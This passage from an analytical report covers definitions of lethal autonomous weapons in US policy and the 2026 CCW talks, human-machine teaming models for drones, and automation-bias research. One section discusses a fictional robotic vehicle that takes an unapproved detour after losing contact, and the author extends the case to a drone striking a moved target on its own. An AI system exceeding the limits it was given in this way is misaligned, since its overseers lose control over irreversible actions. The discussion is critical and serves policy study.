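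The directive partly anticipates this. It usually requires senior review of a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, even if crews mostly use the semi-autonomous one, but not of a weapon that has the sensors and software for autonomous use and no mode intended for it. The safeguard for the second kind of weapon is that commanders must get approval before changing how they use it. That rule may work well in a disciplined force in peacetime, but it is easier to undo than a physical limit.

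### The revision ordered in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump directed the US military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Just Security describes a White House memorandum, apparently the same order, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09, a period that would have ended in early September. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so it is not known what, if anything, the Pentagon has changed.

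Just Security called for updating the directive rather than overhauling it. It asked the Pentagon to specify how tightly bounded a target group must be and how the directive's categories apply to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. The company Scale AI calls the use of such agents "agentic warfare". These agents could do much of the deciding before any weapon is involved, and it is unclear where they fit in a directive that classifies individual weapons.

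### The Geneva text up to June 2026

The main international attempt at a definition comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. In 2023 the parties asked a Group of Governmental Experts to draw up elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the group had to agree by consensus and without prejudging the instrument's nature, which left open whether it would be binding. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put the proposals into a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it after each round of talks.

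The November 2024 version described a lethal autonomous weapon system as an "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. Deciding which functions the combination had to perform was harder. The May 2025 version apparently named two, selecting and engaging a target. In September 2025, delegations disagreed about whether to also include "identify". Varella (2025) reports in *Make It or Break It* that the chair rewrote the passage during that session and that the Red Cross then offered its own wording.

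Adding a requirement to a definition can make it cover fewer weapons. If a definition requires a weapon to identify, select *and* engage a target, it excludes one that does only two of these. Suppose staff have identified every vehicle in a convoy and the weapon chooses which one to hit. The weapon selects and engages, but its owner could argue that the definition doesn't cover it because people identified the vehicles. The owner of the weapon in case B might even claim that the operator identified the target by loading a launcher profile.

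The December 2025 version dealt with the second argument. It restored "identify", so the system had to be able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator in those tasks. But the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) added a subparagraph under which a system is not excluded merely because a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* confirms that the chair added it to answer fears that "identify" would narrow the scope. This wording clearly covers the weapon in case B. The convoy is a harder case, because staff who identify particular vehicles have done more than set parameters.

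For weapons covered by the definition, the December text would have had states limit target types, duration, area and number of engagements, and ensure that they could deactivate the weapon in time or that it would disable itself. It also asked states to counter automation bias. A government that objects to such limits can reject them openly or seek a definition that excludes its weapons.

By June 2026 the text referred to "functionally integrated" technological components, but the three functions were unchanged in the version Sari quotes. His later commentary, EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), explains that a weather station sending data to a missile battery is not functionally integrated, and so is not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it.

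### Targets that people have already chosen

When the experts met for their last session on 31 August 2026, the second sentence of the subparagraph on target parameters excluded systems for which people had already determined the specific target or group of targets. Some governments wanted this exclusion to protect ordinary fire-and-forget weapons. Ireland called the sentence a loophole, according to an automatic transcript of the debate in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Its delegate argued that the operator's assessment of the target degrades more the longer a system operates and the further it travels. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack, and Ireland, Panama and New Zealand supported the idea or spoke well of it.

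The case of the scattered tanks supports Ireland's point. An operator who identified a formation before launch has determined a specific group of targets. Without a time limit, the exclusion could therefore cover a swarm that is now searching the countryside for tanks.

Another dispute was about word order. The draft referred to a "specific group of targets", but the Red Cross, Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh preferred a "group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained that the first phrase could let a system pick individual targets within a broader category, whereas the second makes clear that a person has determined each one. Under the second phrase, submunitions that choose among ten tanks would count as autonomous unless a person had specified every tank they could attack. Spain and South Korea thought the extra "specific" added little or nothing, but the choice of phrase can change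 whether those submunitions count as autonomous.

The chair kept "specific group of targets" but recorded an interpretation of it. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the phrase means a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If people give the system only a category and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the exclusion does not apply. This interpretation is close to the US concept of a specific target group and has the same weakness, since as recorded it sets no point at which a formation stops being one.

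### The final wording of September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus that evening. Paragraph 25, as quoted by EJIL: Talk!, describes weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results and without intervention by its operator.

The phrase "capable of" makes the description clearly different from US policy. The chair recorded that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its designers' purpose or its primary function, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to use those criteria. A drone that can search for and attack vehicles by itself would be covered even if its owner forbids crews to use it that way. Under US policy, the same drone could be semi-autonomous as long as it had no mode intended for autonomous use.

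It is still unclear whether the description covers a drone with two modes when a pilot uses it to attack one launcher that the pilot has picked. The drone's capability brings it within the description, but the pilot's choice of a specific target seems to exclude it. The chair asked states to read the sentences together, but that does not settle which one prevails.

"Operating together" replaced "functionally integrated" because delegations understood the older phrase in different ways. The chair maintained that the meaning was the same. Sari doubts this in EJIL: Talk!, and the doubt seems justified. Components can work together in a loose network where one sensor finds a target today and another tomorrow. If a component only has to be capable of contributing, a radar or an analysis program that is not itself a weapon might count as part of one, and states might have to review its legality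 on that basis.

This affects the recommendation software in case C. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, concluded from an earlier version of the rolling text that decision-support systems were not covered. That should remain true while an officer approves each target, because the approval is a human intervention. But if an armed force connects the same software directly to a weapon and removes the officer, the software becomes part of the combination that identifies, selects and engages targets, even if its code is unchanged.

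The reference to loss of life was another compromise. Israel and South Korea wanted the paragraph to mention lethal force, while Panama objected that "lethal" has no basis in the law of war, which also protects people from injury and civilian objects from damage. The final version mentions loss of life, but a subparagraph keeps a system within the description even if a particular use of it kills nobody, such as a drone strike on an empty truck.

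Several governments agreed to this with reservations. Turkey declared that the paragraph was only descriptive, and that references to human judgment and control did not create a new legal standard or require constant human control while a weapon is in use. It also opposed basing a binding treaty on the group's work.

### The Red Cross definition

The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a generalised target profile. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. A missile that locks on to a target the user has already defined falls outside this definition without a separate exception.

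This definition is the closest of the three to decision autonomy because it depends on whether the user chose the specific target. It would probably also cover the submunitions over the tank formation. Here is how the definitions apply to some of the weapons discussed so far.

| System | US directive | Geneva text of September 2026 | Red Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile in case A | Semi-autonomous | Not covered | Not autonomous |
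| Weapon in case B | Autonomous | Covered | Autonomous |
| Submunitions that divide up a chosen tank formation | Semi-autonomous | Not covered, on the chair's interpretation | Probably autonomous |
| Software in case C | Outside the directive | Not covered while a person approves each target | Decision support, not a weapon |
| Landmine | Outside the directive | Unclear | Autonomous |

The landmine is unclear in the Geneva text because it is debatable whether a pressure plate "identifies" anything.

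The ICRC can use a broad definition because it does not want to ban everything the definition covers. In a working paper for the last session, the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and restricting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as rocket launchers but not schools that soldiers have occupied. A government that expects a ban on everything within a definition has more reason to keep it narrow.

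### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, where the parties had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. In September 2025 Brazil had spoken for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. By August 2026 more than 70 states held that position, including 66 parties to the convention, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026).

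Supporters of a treaty were not especially happy with the report. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress in the talks, but considered it a good enough foundation. Austria told a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. It also warned that another mandate only to discuss the subject would resolve nothing, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

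At the same meeting, Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted that people must control these weapons and wanted each state to decide how. China supported continuing to develop rules within the convention and a next mandate that all parties could accept. It did not define an autonomous weapon in its statement.

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked the mandate, which they could do because the convention works by consensus. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the law of war already governs these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Stop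 Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, a looser test than it used for its figure of 70.

The parties settled on a two-year mandate for the expert group to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted and said it delays a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people.

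Both assessments have some merit. The group's previous task was to formulate elements, and drafting an instrument is a more definite task. But governments will negotiate each sentence without knowing whether it will bind them, so cautious ones have reason to resist strong wording in case it becomes law.

The definition can also change, since paragraph 25 does not prejudge future understandings. Sari expects the questions it leaves unresolved to return in any negotiations. The exclusion for targets that people have already chosen will probably be among the most contested, because Ireland and others accepted it only after arguing that a person's choice goes out of date.

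## How do human-machine teams divide deciding from executing?

The harm an out-of-date choice of target can do depends on what the person and the machine do afterward. Someone may still be watching the launcher, or the weapon may need a person's approval again if the launcher moves. Planning these steps is part of human-machine teaming, which means designing how people and machines work as one unit, with tasks and authority divided between them. Any such design must specify what the person commits to, what the machine may vary, and what returns control to the person.

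### Sharkey's five levels

Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, a short guide for governments in the Geneva talks, distinguishes five levels of control:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
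5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

All five levels concern the same decision (what to attack), unlike the levels of the older ten-level automation scale. Case A is at level 1. Case C is at level 3, or at level 2 if the software offers the officer several launchers. Case B is at level 5, and a veto button would move it to level 4.

Sharkey considers level 1 ideal if the person understands the situation in the target area at the time of the attack, has time to think and can quickly suspend the attack. Level 2 could be acceptable if the person deliberates, although a hurried officer may be tempted to take the top target on a ranked list. Sharkey rejects the other three levels. The objection to level 3 is based on automation bias, so it is only as strong as the evidence that people accept a machine's wrong proposals.

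Rejecting Sharkey's level 3 outright seems too strict, because the levels are based on who proposes the target, not how carefully anyone examines it. An officer who spends an hour on the software's proposal and orders another drone pass is still at level 3. An operator who glances at a video feed and picks the first truck that looks like a launcher doesn't meet the standard for level 1, but doesn't fit any other level either.

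In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini keep the levels with small changes, but make the required level depend on the mission, the place and how the weapon works. Levels 1 and 2 are their default, and states would have to agree internationally on any exceptions. They would accept level 3 for targets that planners have already identified and mapped, because people made the real decision during planning. They might accept level 4 for weapons such as the Phalanx that defend occupied sites and vehicles, but never level 5. They favor more human control over weapons that loiter, swarm or use learned decision-making, because these features make a weapon less predictable.

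### Approval and time-limited veto

Levels 3 and 4 can look almost the same on a screen. In both, software proposes a launcher and the officer has a button to press. But if the officer does nothing, there is no attack under approval, while the attack goes ahead under a time-limited veto.

Suppose software proposes 20 targets in ten minutes, 5 of them wrong. An officer has time to check 12, including 3 of the wrong ones, and catches all 3. If each attack needs the officer's approval, the force attacks 9 correct targets and no wrong ones, while the 8 unchecked proposals wait. If attacks go ahead unless the officer vetoes them, the force also attacks those 8, for a total of 15 correct targets and 2 wrong ones.

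If the proposed targets are missiles heading for a ship, leaving 8 of them unchecked could sink it. Most trucks on a public road can wait to be checked, and each wrong strike may kill a civilian driver. This difference supports both Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for defensive weapons and Sharkey's objection that using vetoes more widely undermines the law's presumptions in favour of protecting civilians.

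A broken radio link has the same effect as an officer who does nothing. Without the link, a weapon that needs human approval will not start an attack, but one that attacks unless a human vetoes it will, unless its designers have programmed it to stop.

An approval requirement can also work as a veto in practice, without any change to the software. If a unit expects its officers to approve every proposal unless they find a fault within 20 seconds, an officer who has found no fault but is still checking will approve the proposal only because time ran out.

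### Delegation by plays

Approving every step would also waste attention on matters like the flight path that rarely need a person's judgment. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007), Miller and Parasuraman proposed letting a supervisor delegate either a whole task or a small part of one. The supervisor and the machine would share a model of how large tasks break into smaller ones. The idea comes from a sports team's playbook. A coach calls a play, and the players, who already know its outline, work out the details.

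Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning armed drone missions. It offered three plays: interdiction, airfield denial, and suppression of enemy air defences. An operator who chose airfield denial had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator could also specify other details, such as which aircraft to use, or leave them to the planning software. As few as five selections could produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

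The software had to report back if it could not make a plan, for example because the aircraft lacked the fuel to reach the target. For use in flight, Miller wanted it to keep monitoring the mission and report if equipment failures, headwinds or enemy action made the plan unlikely to succeed. The supervisor keeps overall responsibility and the corresponding authority, and each act of delegation sets limits within which the machine may act.

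A play can leave the choice of target with the person or give it to the machine. For example, an airfield has hangars, aircraft and fuel tanks. If the operator marks one hangar, the drones have only execution autonomy. If the operator names only the airfield, the machine has to choose what to hit there.

Miller lists five ways for a supervisor to delegate to a machine. The supervisor can prescribe a plan ("strike this launcher"), require something ("approach from the north") or forbid something ("stay away from the village"), and all three can leave the choice of target with the person. The supervisor can also set a goal, such as "no working launchers in this valley by noon", or give the machine a policy, which assigns values to outcomes. Either can hand the choice of target to the machine.

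Miller's own example of a policy was for sharing radio bandwidth. A hypothetical version for weapons gives 10 points for each launcher destroyed and subtracts 20 for a strike close to a house. A machine following this policy would not attack a single launcher beside a house, because the strike would score −10. But if one strike would destroy three launchers beside the house, the score would be +10 and the machine would attack, even though the officer who wrote the policy may have meant to protect the house in every case.

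### Designing for mutual dependence

Delegation works best when a person can hand over a task and leave it alone. In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue that splitting a job into tasks and allocating them neglects how the tasks affect one another. They give the example of a guide dog, which helps a blind person navigate but creates a new need for the person to control where it leads. Similarly, a drone that flies itself relieves its pilot of steering, but the pilot then needs a way to know what the drone is doing.

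They therefore ask designers to provide three properties. Observability means that the person and the machine can each perceive the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge, such as which truck the drone is tracking. Predictability means that each can rely on what the other will do, for example if the truck disappears behind trees. Directability means that each can influence the other, as when the operator tells the drone to release its lock. Too much information can be as harmful as too little.

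Johnson and colleagues also separate help that a task requires from help that only improves how it is done. A drone locked on to a launcher can hit it without the operator's help. But if a bus stopped beside the launcher, the drone could warn the operator, who would then have a reason to reconsider.

The method builds on an earlier system in which a robot asked a person questions such as whether the objects ahead were rocks. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself. That rule is sensible for a robot crossing a field, but in a weapon that asked "Is this a launcher?", it would let the machine choose the target whenever the operator was too busy to answer in time.

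Johnson and colleagues illustrate their method with a virtual competition for disaster-response robots, in which no enemy tried to cut the robots off from their operators. Jamming removes both observability and directability, leaving only predictability, so an operator who expects jamming needs to know before launch exactly what the drone will do on its own.

Here is how each arrangement could work in an attack on the launcher.

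| Arrangement | What the person commits to | What the machine may vary | What returns control to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person picks (level 1) | One launcher | Steering | An order to abort, while the link works |
| Choice from a list (level 2) | One launcher on the list | Which vehicles to list, then steering | Each new list |
| Approval (level 3) | The launcher that the software proposed | Which vehicle to propose, then steering | Each new proposal |
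| Time-limited veto (level 4) | A category of target and rules for attacking it | Which launcher to attack | An objection before time runs out |
| No involvement (level 5) | A category and an area | Which launcher to attack, and when | Nothing, once the weapon is active |
| Play | A task with its target and limits | Route, timing and choice of drone | A report that the plan will not work, or a new instruction |
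| Mutual dependence | A joint task whose division can change | Parts of the task that the person can follow and redirect | A warning or question from the drone, or the person's own intervention |

### Collaborative combat aircraft

The US Air Force is applying these ideas to collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed fighters that fly alongside crewed ones. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that two designs are in production, Anduril's FQ-44 Fury and General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance. The Air Force wants them to start entering service around the end of the decade and plans to have at least 500 by 2032.

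The Fury and Vengeance drones have both fired missiles in tests. The Air Force announced in July 2026 that a YFQ-44A, the test version of the Fury, had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*). In November, the Vengeance fired a missile from its internal weapons bay, which Rogoway (2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*) calls a first for a drone of this kind. Between those tests, an F-22 pilot controlled a Fury from the cockpit for the first time, Trevithick reported in October (2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). F-22 pilots are due to be the first to command these drones from the air.

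The U.S. Air Force states in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that the drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release any weapon. General Dale White, who oversees the programme, described the July test rather differently. TWZ's *YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* quotes him as saying that the drones can execute the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

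The two statements are compatible if the pilot decides on the shot and the drone carries it out. UK Defence Journal's *US Air Force drone fires AIM-120 in live test* describes this arrangement, in which a person sets the parameters and authorises the use of the weapon, and onboard automation then performs parts of the sequence. Two machines would carry out the person's decision, since the drone launches the missile and the missile homes on the target.

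Whether the pilot or the drone chooses the target depends on what the pilot may include in the parameters. "Fire at the aircraft I have marked once it is in range" leaves the choice with the pilot. "Fire at any hostile aircraft in this area for the next five minutes" gives it to the drone, although the pilot has authorised the shot in advance. The Air Force's rule allows only a person to decide to release a weapon, which seems to exclude the second instruction. The rule would be clearer if it required the pilot to choose each target.

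Even under the stricter reading, the pilot may depend heavily on software. The drones will carry sensors far ahead of the fighter, so a pilot will often have to decide about an aircraft that only the drones have detected. This resembles case C, except that the pilot has seconds instead of minutes to decide.

The tests provide little evidence of how well pilots will command the drones. Before the live shots, the Air Force checked that the drones carried out operators' commands precisely, but this does not show whether an overloaded pilot will give the right command. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, told a conference on 1 December 2026 that cognitive load was already overwhelming operators generally. According to Trevithick, Cropsey believes that choosing what to shoot has to become a "largely intuitive decision" for the person in the fight.

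This conflicts with Sharkey's approach. Sharkey worries mainly that fast, automatic reasoning jumps to conclusions and suppresses doubt, and proposes allowing time for slower thought. Cropsey is probably right that a pilot in combat cannot study a complicated display, and a clear display may leave more time for judgment. But a display can also make a decision feel intuitive by hiding the information that would have caused doubt.

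Australia has a similar drone, the MQ-28 Ghost Bat. In *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, Visser (2026) imagines several of them joining crewed F-35A fighters against enemy air defences. The drones recommend a new formation when a threat appears. The mission commander sets limits and lets them make small manoeuvres on their own, but keeps authority over lethal force. This division is sensible, but where the drones fly affects which radars they detect and show to the commander, so manoeuvre and targeting are not fully separate.

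### The Altius and drone groups under one operator

Anduril also makes the Altius 600 and 700, smaller drones that run on its Lattice software. Just Security reports that the drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another to hunt and attack them. Anduril advertises teams of such systems "under the command of a single human operator", who supervises and can intervene, which is close to level 4.

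In practice the Altius reportedly waits for an operator's approval, which is level 3. The evidence is a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, who had an interest in presenting the product as firmly under control. The interview is also three years old, and a force that wanted each operator to run more drones would have a strong reason to relax the requirement.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a formula that shows how strong that reason is. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person must spend with it before it can be left again. (Olsen and Goodrich call this interaction effort, since thinking about a robot takes effort even when nobody is touching the controls.) One full cycle for a drone lasts for the sum of the two, and the drone needs the person only during the interaction.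 The number of drones that one person can handle is therefore

machines per person = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If each approval takes 30 seconds and a drone can then operate unattended for 270 seconds, the drone needs a tenth of a person's time, so one person can handle ten drones. If the drone can operate unattended for only 30 seconds, one person can handle two.

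These figures are upper limits because they assume the drones take turns. If ten drones instead ask for approval at random moments, and the checks vary in length but average 30 seconds, a request waits about 61 seconds on average before the operator starts on it. This estimate comes from a standard queueing calculation in which the times between requests and the lengths of the checks are exponentially distributed. A launcher moving at 10 metres per second travels about 600 metres in 61 seconds. With six drones, the average wait falls to about 22 seconds.

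In a simulation of uncrewed aircraft, Cummings and Mitchell's *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (2008) found that including the time vehicles spend waiting for attention cut the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67%. The main cause was loss of situation awareness, in which a vehicle waits because its operator hasn't noticed that it needs attention. Even in a highly automated system where the operator steps in only when necessary, known as management by exception, the number fell by 36%.

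A fighter pilot also has an aircraft to fly. If drones can have only a third of the pilot's attention, the number the pilot can manage falls from ten to three. That matches the lowest ratio of drones to crewed fighters that Trevithick mentions; the highest is eight. If the pilot managed eight drones in the same share of attention, with 30-second interactions, each drone would have to work alone for 11.5 minutes at a time, which is very long in air combat.

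### The pressure to shorten or drop approvals

According to the formula, an armed force can let each operator control more drones either by building drones that need attention less often or by shortening each interaction.

| Time per approval | Drones per person, 270 seconds of neglect time | Drones per person, 30 seconds of neglect time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 10 | 2 |
| 15 seconds | 19 | 3 |
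| 10 seconds | 28 | 4 |
| 5 seconds | 55 | 7 |

Halving the approval time from 30 to 15 seconds nearly doubles the number of drones one person can operate. To get the same result with 30-second approvals, engineers would have to double the neglect time, which is how long a drone can operate without human attention, to 540 seconds. That could take years, while a commander can shorten approvals with an order. Dropping approvals removes this limit, and the operator is then occupied only by tasks such as launch and recovery.

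Operators are probably under the most pressure where checks are most needed. A drone may find something that fits its target profile every few minutes over an empty plain, but every 30 seconds over a busy road, where many of the matches will be lorries. The extra traffic shortens the drone's neglect time, so the operator has to choose between running fewer drones and checking each match less carefully.

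Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can gain neglect time by moving more slowly, which may defeat the purpose of using it. They add that supervising more robots makes each interaction harder, because the person has to remember what each one was doing, and that people who don't trust a robot intervene sooner than they need to.

A force can gain capacity without weakening the check on targets. Suppose an operator spends 20 of the 30 seconds on routes and fuel and 10 on the target. A play that automates routes and fuel would raise the number of drones from 10 to 28 and leave the 10-second check unchanged. A force could also decide how long the check should take and use that to set the number of drones. If a proper review of a target takes two minutes and the neglect time is 270 seconds, the formula allows three drones per person, so thirty drones would need ten people to approve their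 targets.

### Meaningful human command

Another response is to change what people expect of the person in charge. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that human control, as governments and campaigners usually understand it, conflicts with the reasons for having autonomous machines. Jamming can make continuous control impossible, and waiting for a person slows the machine down. They propose mission command instead, which most Western armies say they use with human subordinates. A commander states a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and the subordinate decides how to carry it out.

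In their fictional example, a robotic vehicle takes a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers the commander three routes, and the commander chooses the partly covered one. The vehicle must report back at once if its risk of detection rises above normal limits. It must also notify the commander, with a recommendation, if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time. When dust makes the vehicle more visible, it slows down, which adds 2–3%, and only informs the commander. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour once contact returns.

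Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show. That is persuasive for an ambulance, because stopping in the woods could have killed the patient, but much less so for a weapon. Suppose a drone has orders to strike one launcher and to report if the launcher leaves the road. The launcher turns into a village after the drone has lost its communications link. By the same reasoning, the drone could strike anyway because its commander wanted the launcher destroyed, and later approval could not undo the strike. Under US policy, the drone would instead have to stop or get further input.

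The proposal could deal with this by separating limits that a machine may relax when it loses contact from limits it may never relax. A 5% limit on travel time belongs in the first group, and the identity of the target in the second. An earlier version of the idea, which Hepworth and colleagues credit to Devitt, comes closer to this. It uses instructions written in advance for a range of situations, modelled on the directives patients write about their future medical care.

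### Humans as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people at first treat autonomous and opaque systems somewhat like working dogs, acting as handlers instead of users. A handler cannot inspect a dog's reasoning but learns from training what it does well and where it fails, and remains responsible for what happens after letting it off the lead. Wood argues that this makes human responsibility clear and traceable.

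The proposal also relies on a distinction between trust in a machine's performance and moral trust. People may trust a machine to be capable and reliable without having any reason to trust it morally. A weapon that hits enemy vehicles every time may do so even when civilians are standing next to them. One that strikes less reliably may be the better weapon if it holds fire because civilians are present. A handler therefore has to know when the system will hold fire as well as how often it succeeds.

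Wood accepts that the analogy is imperfect, and two differences seem especially important for drones. A handler usually works with one dog for years, whereas an operator may have ten drones and lose several in a week. A software update can also change how every drone behaves overnight, making experience with the old version a poor guide to the new one. The handler model would fit better if crews had to retrain after each significant update.

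### Who has authority in a team?

Describing people and machines as a team can make it hard to tell who has authority over an attack. "The team destroyed a launcher" is true in cases A, B and C, but a person found the launcher only in case A. Hepworth and colleagues add to this difficulty by placing accountability partly with the whole military unit. They maintain that a chain of human responsibility always exists, and they are probably right in most cases that somebody ordered the weapon's use. But the person who sent the drones, the person who wrote their limits and the person who approved a target may each have assumed that another would catch a mistake.

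The word also encourages people to attribute motives to machines. In an example from Hepworth and colleagues, a supply vehicle keeps following a platoon's sergeant because a quirk in its programming makes it prioritise a familiar signal, but the soldiers may think it has grown attached and treat it like the platoon's dog. Wood recommends the comparison with dogs as a guide to responsibility, while Hepworth and colleagues see a risk in it. Both can be right, because the comparison can make a handler wary of the machine's habits or lead a soldier to assume it is loyal. Wood's longer-term aim of treating such systems as true collaborators would increase the risk.

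Formal authority can also differ from actual influence. Hepworth and colleagues cite research by Lushenko and Sparrow, who found that US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed machines than in teams directed by machines. Case C looks like the arrangement the cadets preferred, because the officer gives the order. But if the officer approves whatever the software proposes, the team works more like one directed by a machine.

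Team language is still useful to engineers because it draws attention to what a person needs to know while a machine is working. Miller's version avoids much of the problem by making one party the supervisor, who keeps the authority and the responsibility. An attack order could be just as specific by stating who may approve the strike on the launcher, who may call it off, and when the approval lapses.

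## How well do people check and correct automated targeting?

An order requiring a named officer to approve a strike on the launcher protects nobody if that officer accepts wrong recommendations. Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, such as by approving a strike on a lorry mislabelled as a launcher. It can also cause errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software gave no warning, such as by overlooking a bus beside the launcher that the software didn't flag. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment.

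### Information or a recommendation

Software can show an officer which vehicles look like launchers, or it can also recommend which one to attack. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested whether adding a recommendation affects how well people cope with the software's mistakes. Eighteen participants made engagement decisions in a targeting simulation, with software that either organised the information or also recommended a decision. Reliable support made them faster. When software that was usually right made a mistake, their accuracy fell more if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. When the software was wrong more often, both kinds of support reduced accuracy.

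A 2014 meta-analysis found a similar pattern in 18 experiments from several fields. It ranked the levels of automation in each experiment and correlated the ranks with performance; correlations can range from −1 to +1. More automation went with better performance when everything worked (+0.51) and worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). In the six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choice of action, both correlations were stronger, at +0.68 and −0.90.

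The −0.90 needs some caution, because only nine of the 18 experiments tested a breakdown and most participants were students. A breakdown is also easier to notice than a wrong recommendation. An officer knows something has failed when the screen goes blank, but a lorry wrongly labelled "launcher" with a confidence score of 0.93 looks like any other result.

Jamieson and Skraaning consider the meta-analysis's selection of experiments reasonable, but they doubt such models because they think complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and essentially unpredictable. They would rather derive design principles from observation. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the model behind the meta-analysis and argues that simplifying some parts and elaborating others can answer some objections to using it in design. The two positions are closer than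 they seem. A designer can learn from the model that errors are harder to catch once software starts recommending actions, but cannot use it to calculate how many wrong targets a particular crew will approve.

Professional skill does not remove the problem. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than without it, but their performance got significantly worse when the automation was imperfect.

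Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, had 12 pilots fly a simulator while following a course, monitoring a panel of lights and gauges, and attacking ground targets. In one condition, the computer found and identified each target and the pilot released the weapon. In another, the computer also released the weapon. The pilots steered best when the computer handled the whole attack, but they reacted faster to the lights and gauges when they released the weapons themselves (3.28 seconds versus 3.81). They reported no difference in workload.

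The computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated run. With full automation, the pilots noticed the error in all but one case, but only after the computer had released the weapon. Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control of the final release. The result supports this only modestly, because the conditions made errors unusually easy to catch. The runs lasted six minutes, the targets were cubes, spheres and pyramids, and the pilots knew they would have to report how many the computer had destroyed correctly.

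### Identifying aircraft with machine advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on how often people change their minds after getting advice from a machine. The researchers gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received advice they believed came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

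Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. How often they did so after AI advice depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated rate rose from 20% among people with the least background to 25% in the middle, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence, since people with a little knowledge may think they understand AI without recognising its limits.

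These rates include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they are not rates of automation bias. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so following a well-tested adviser would often have been sensible.

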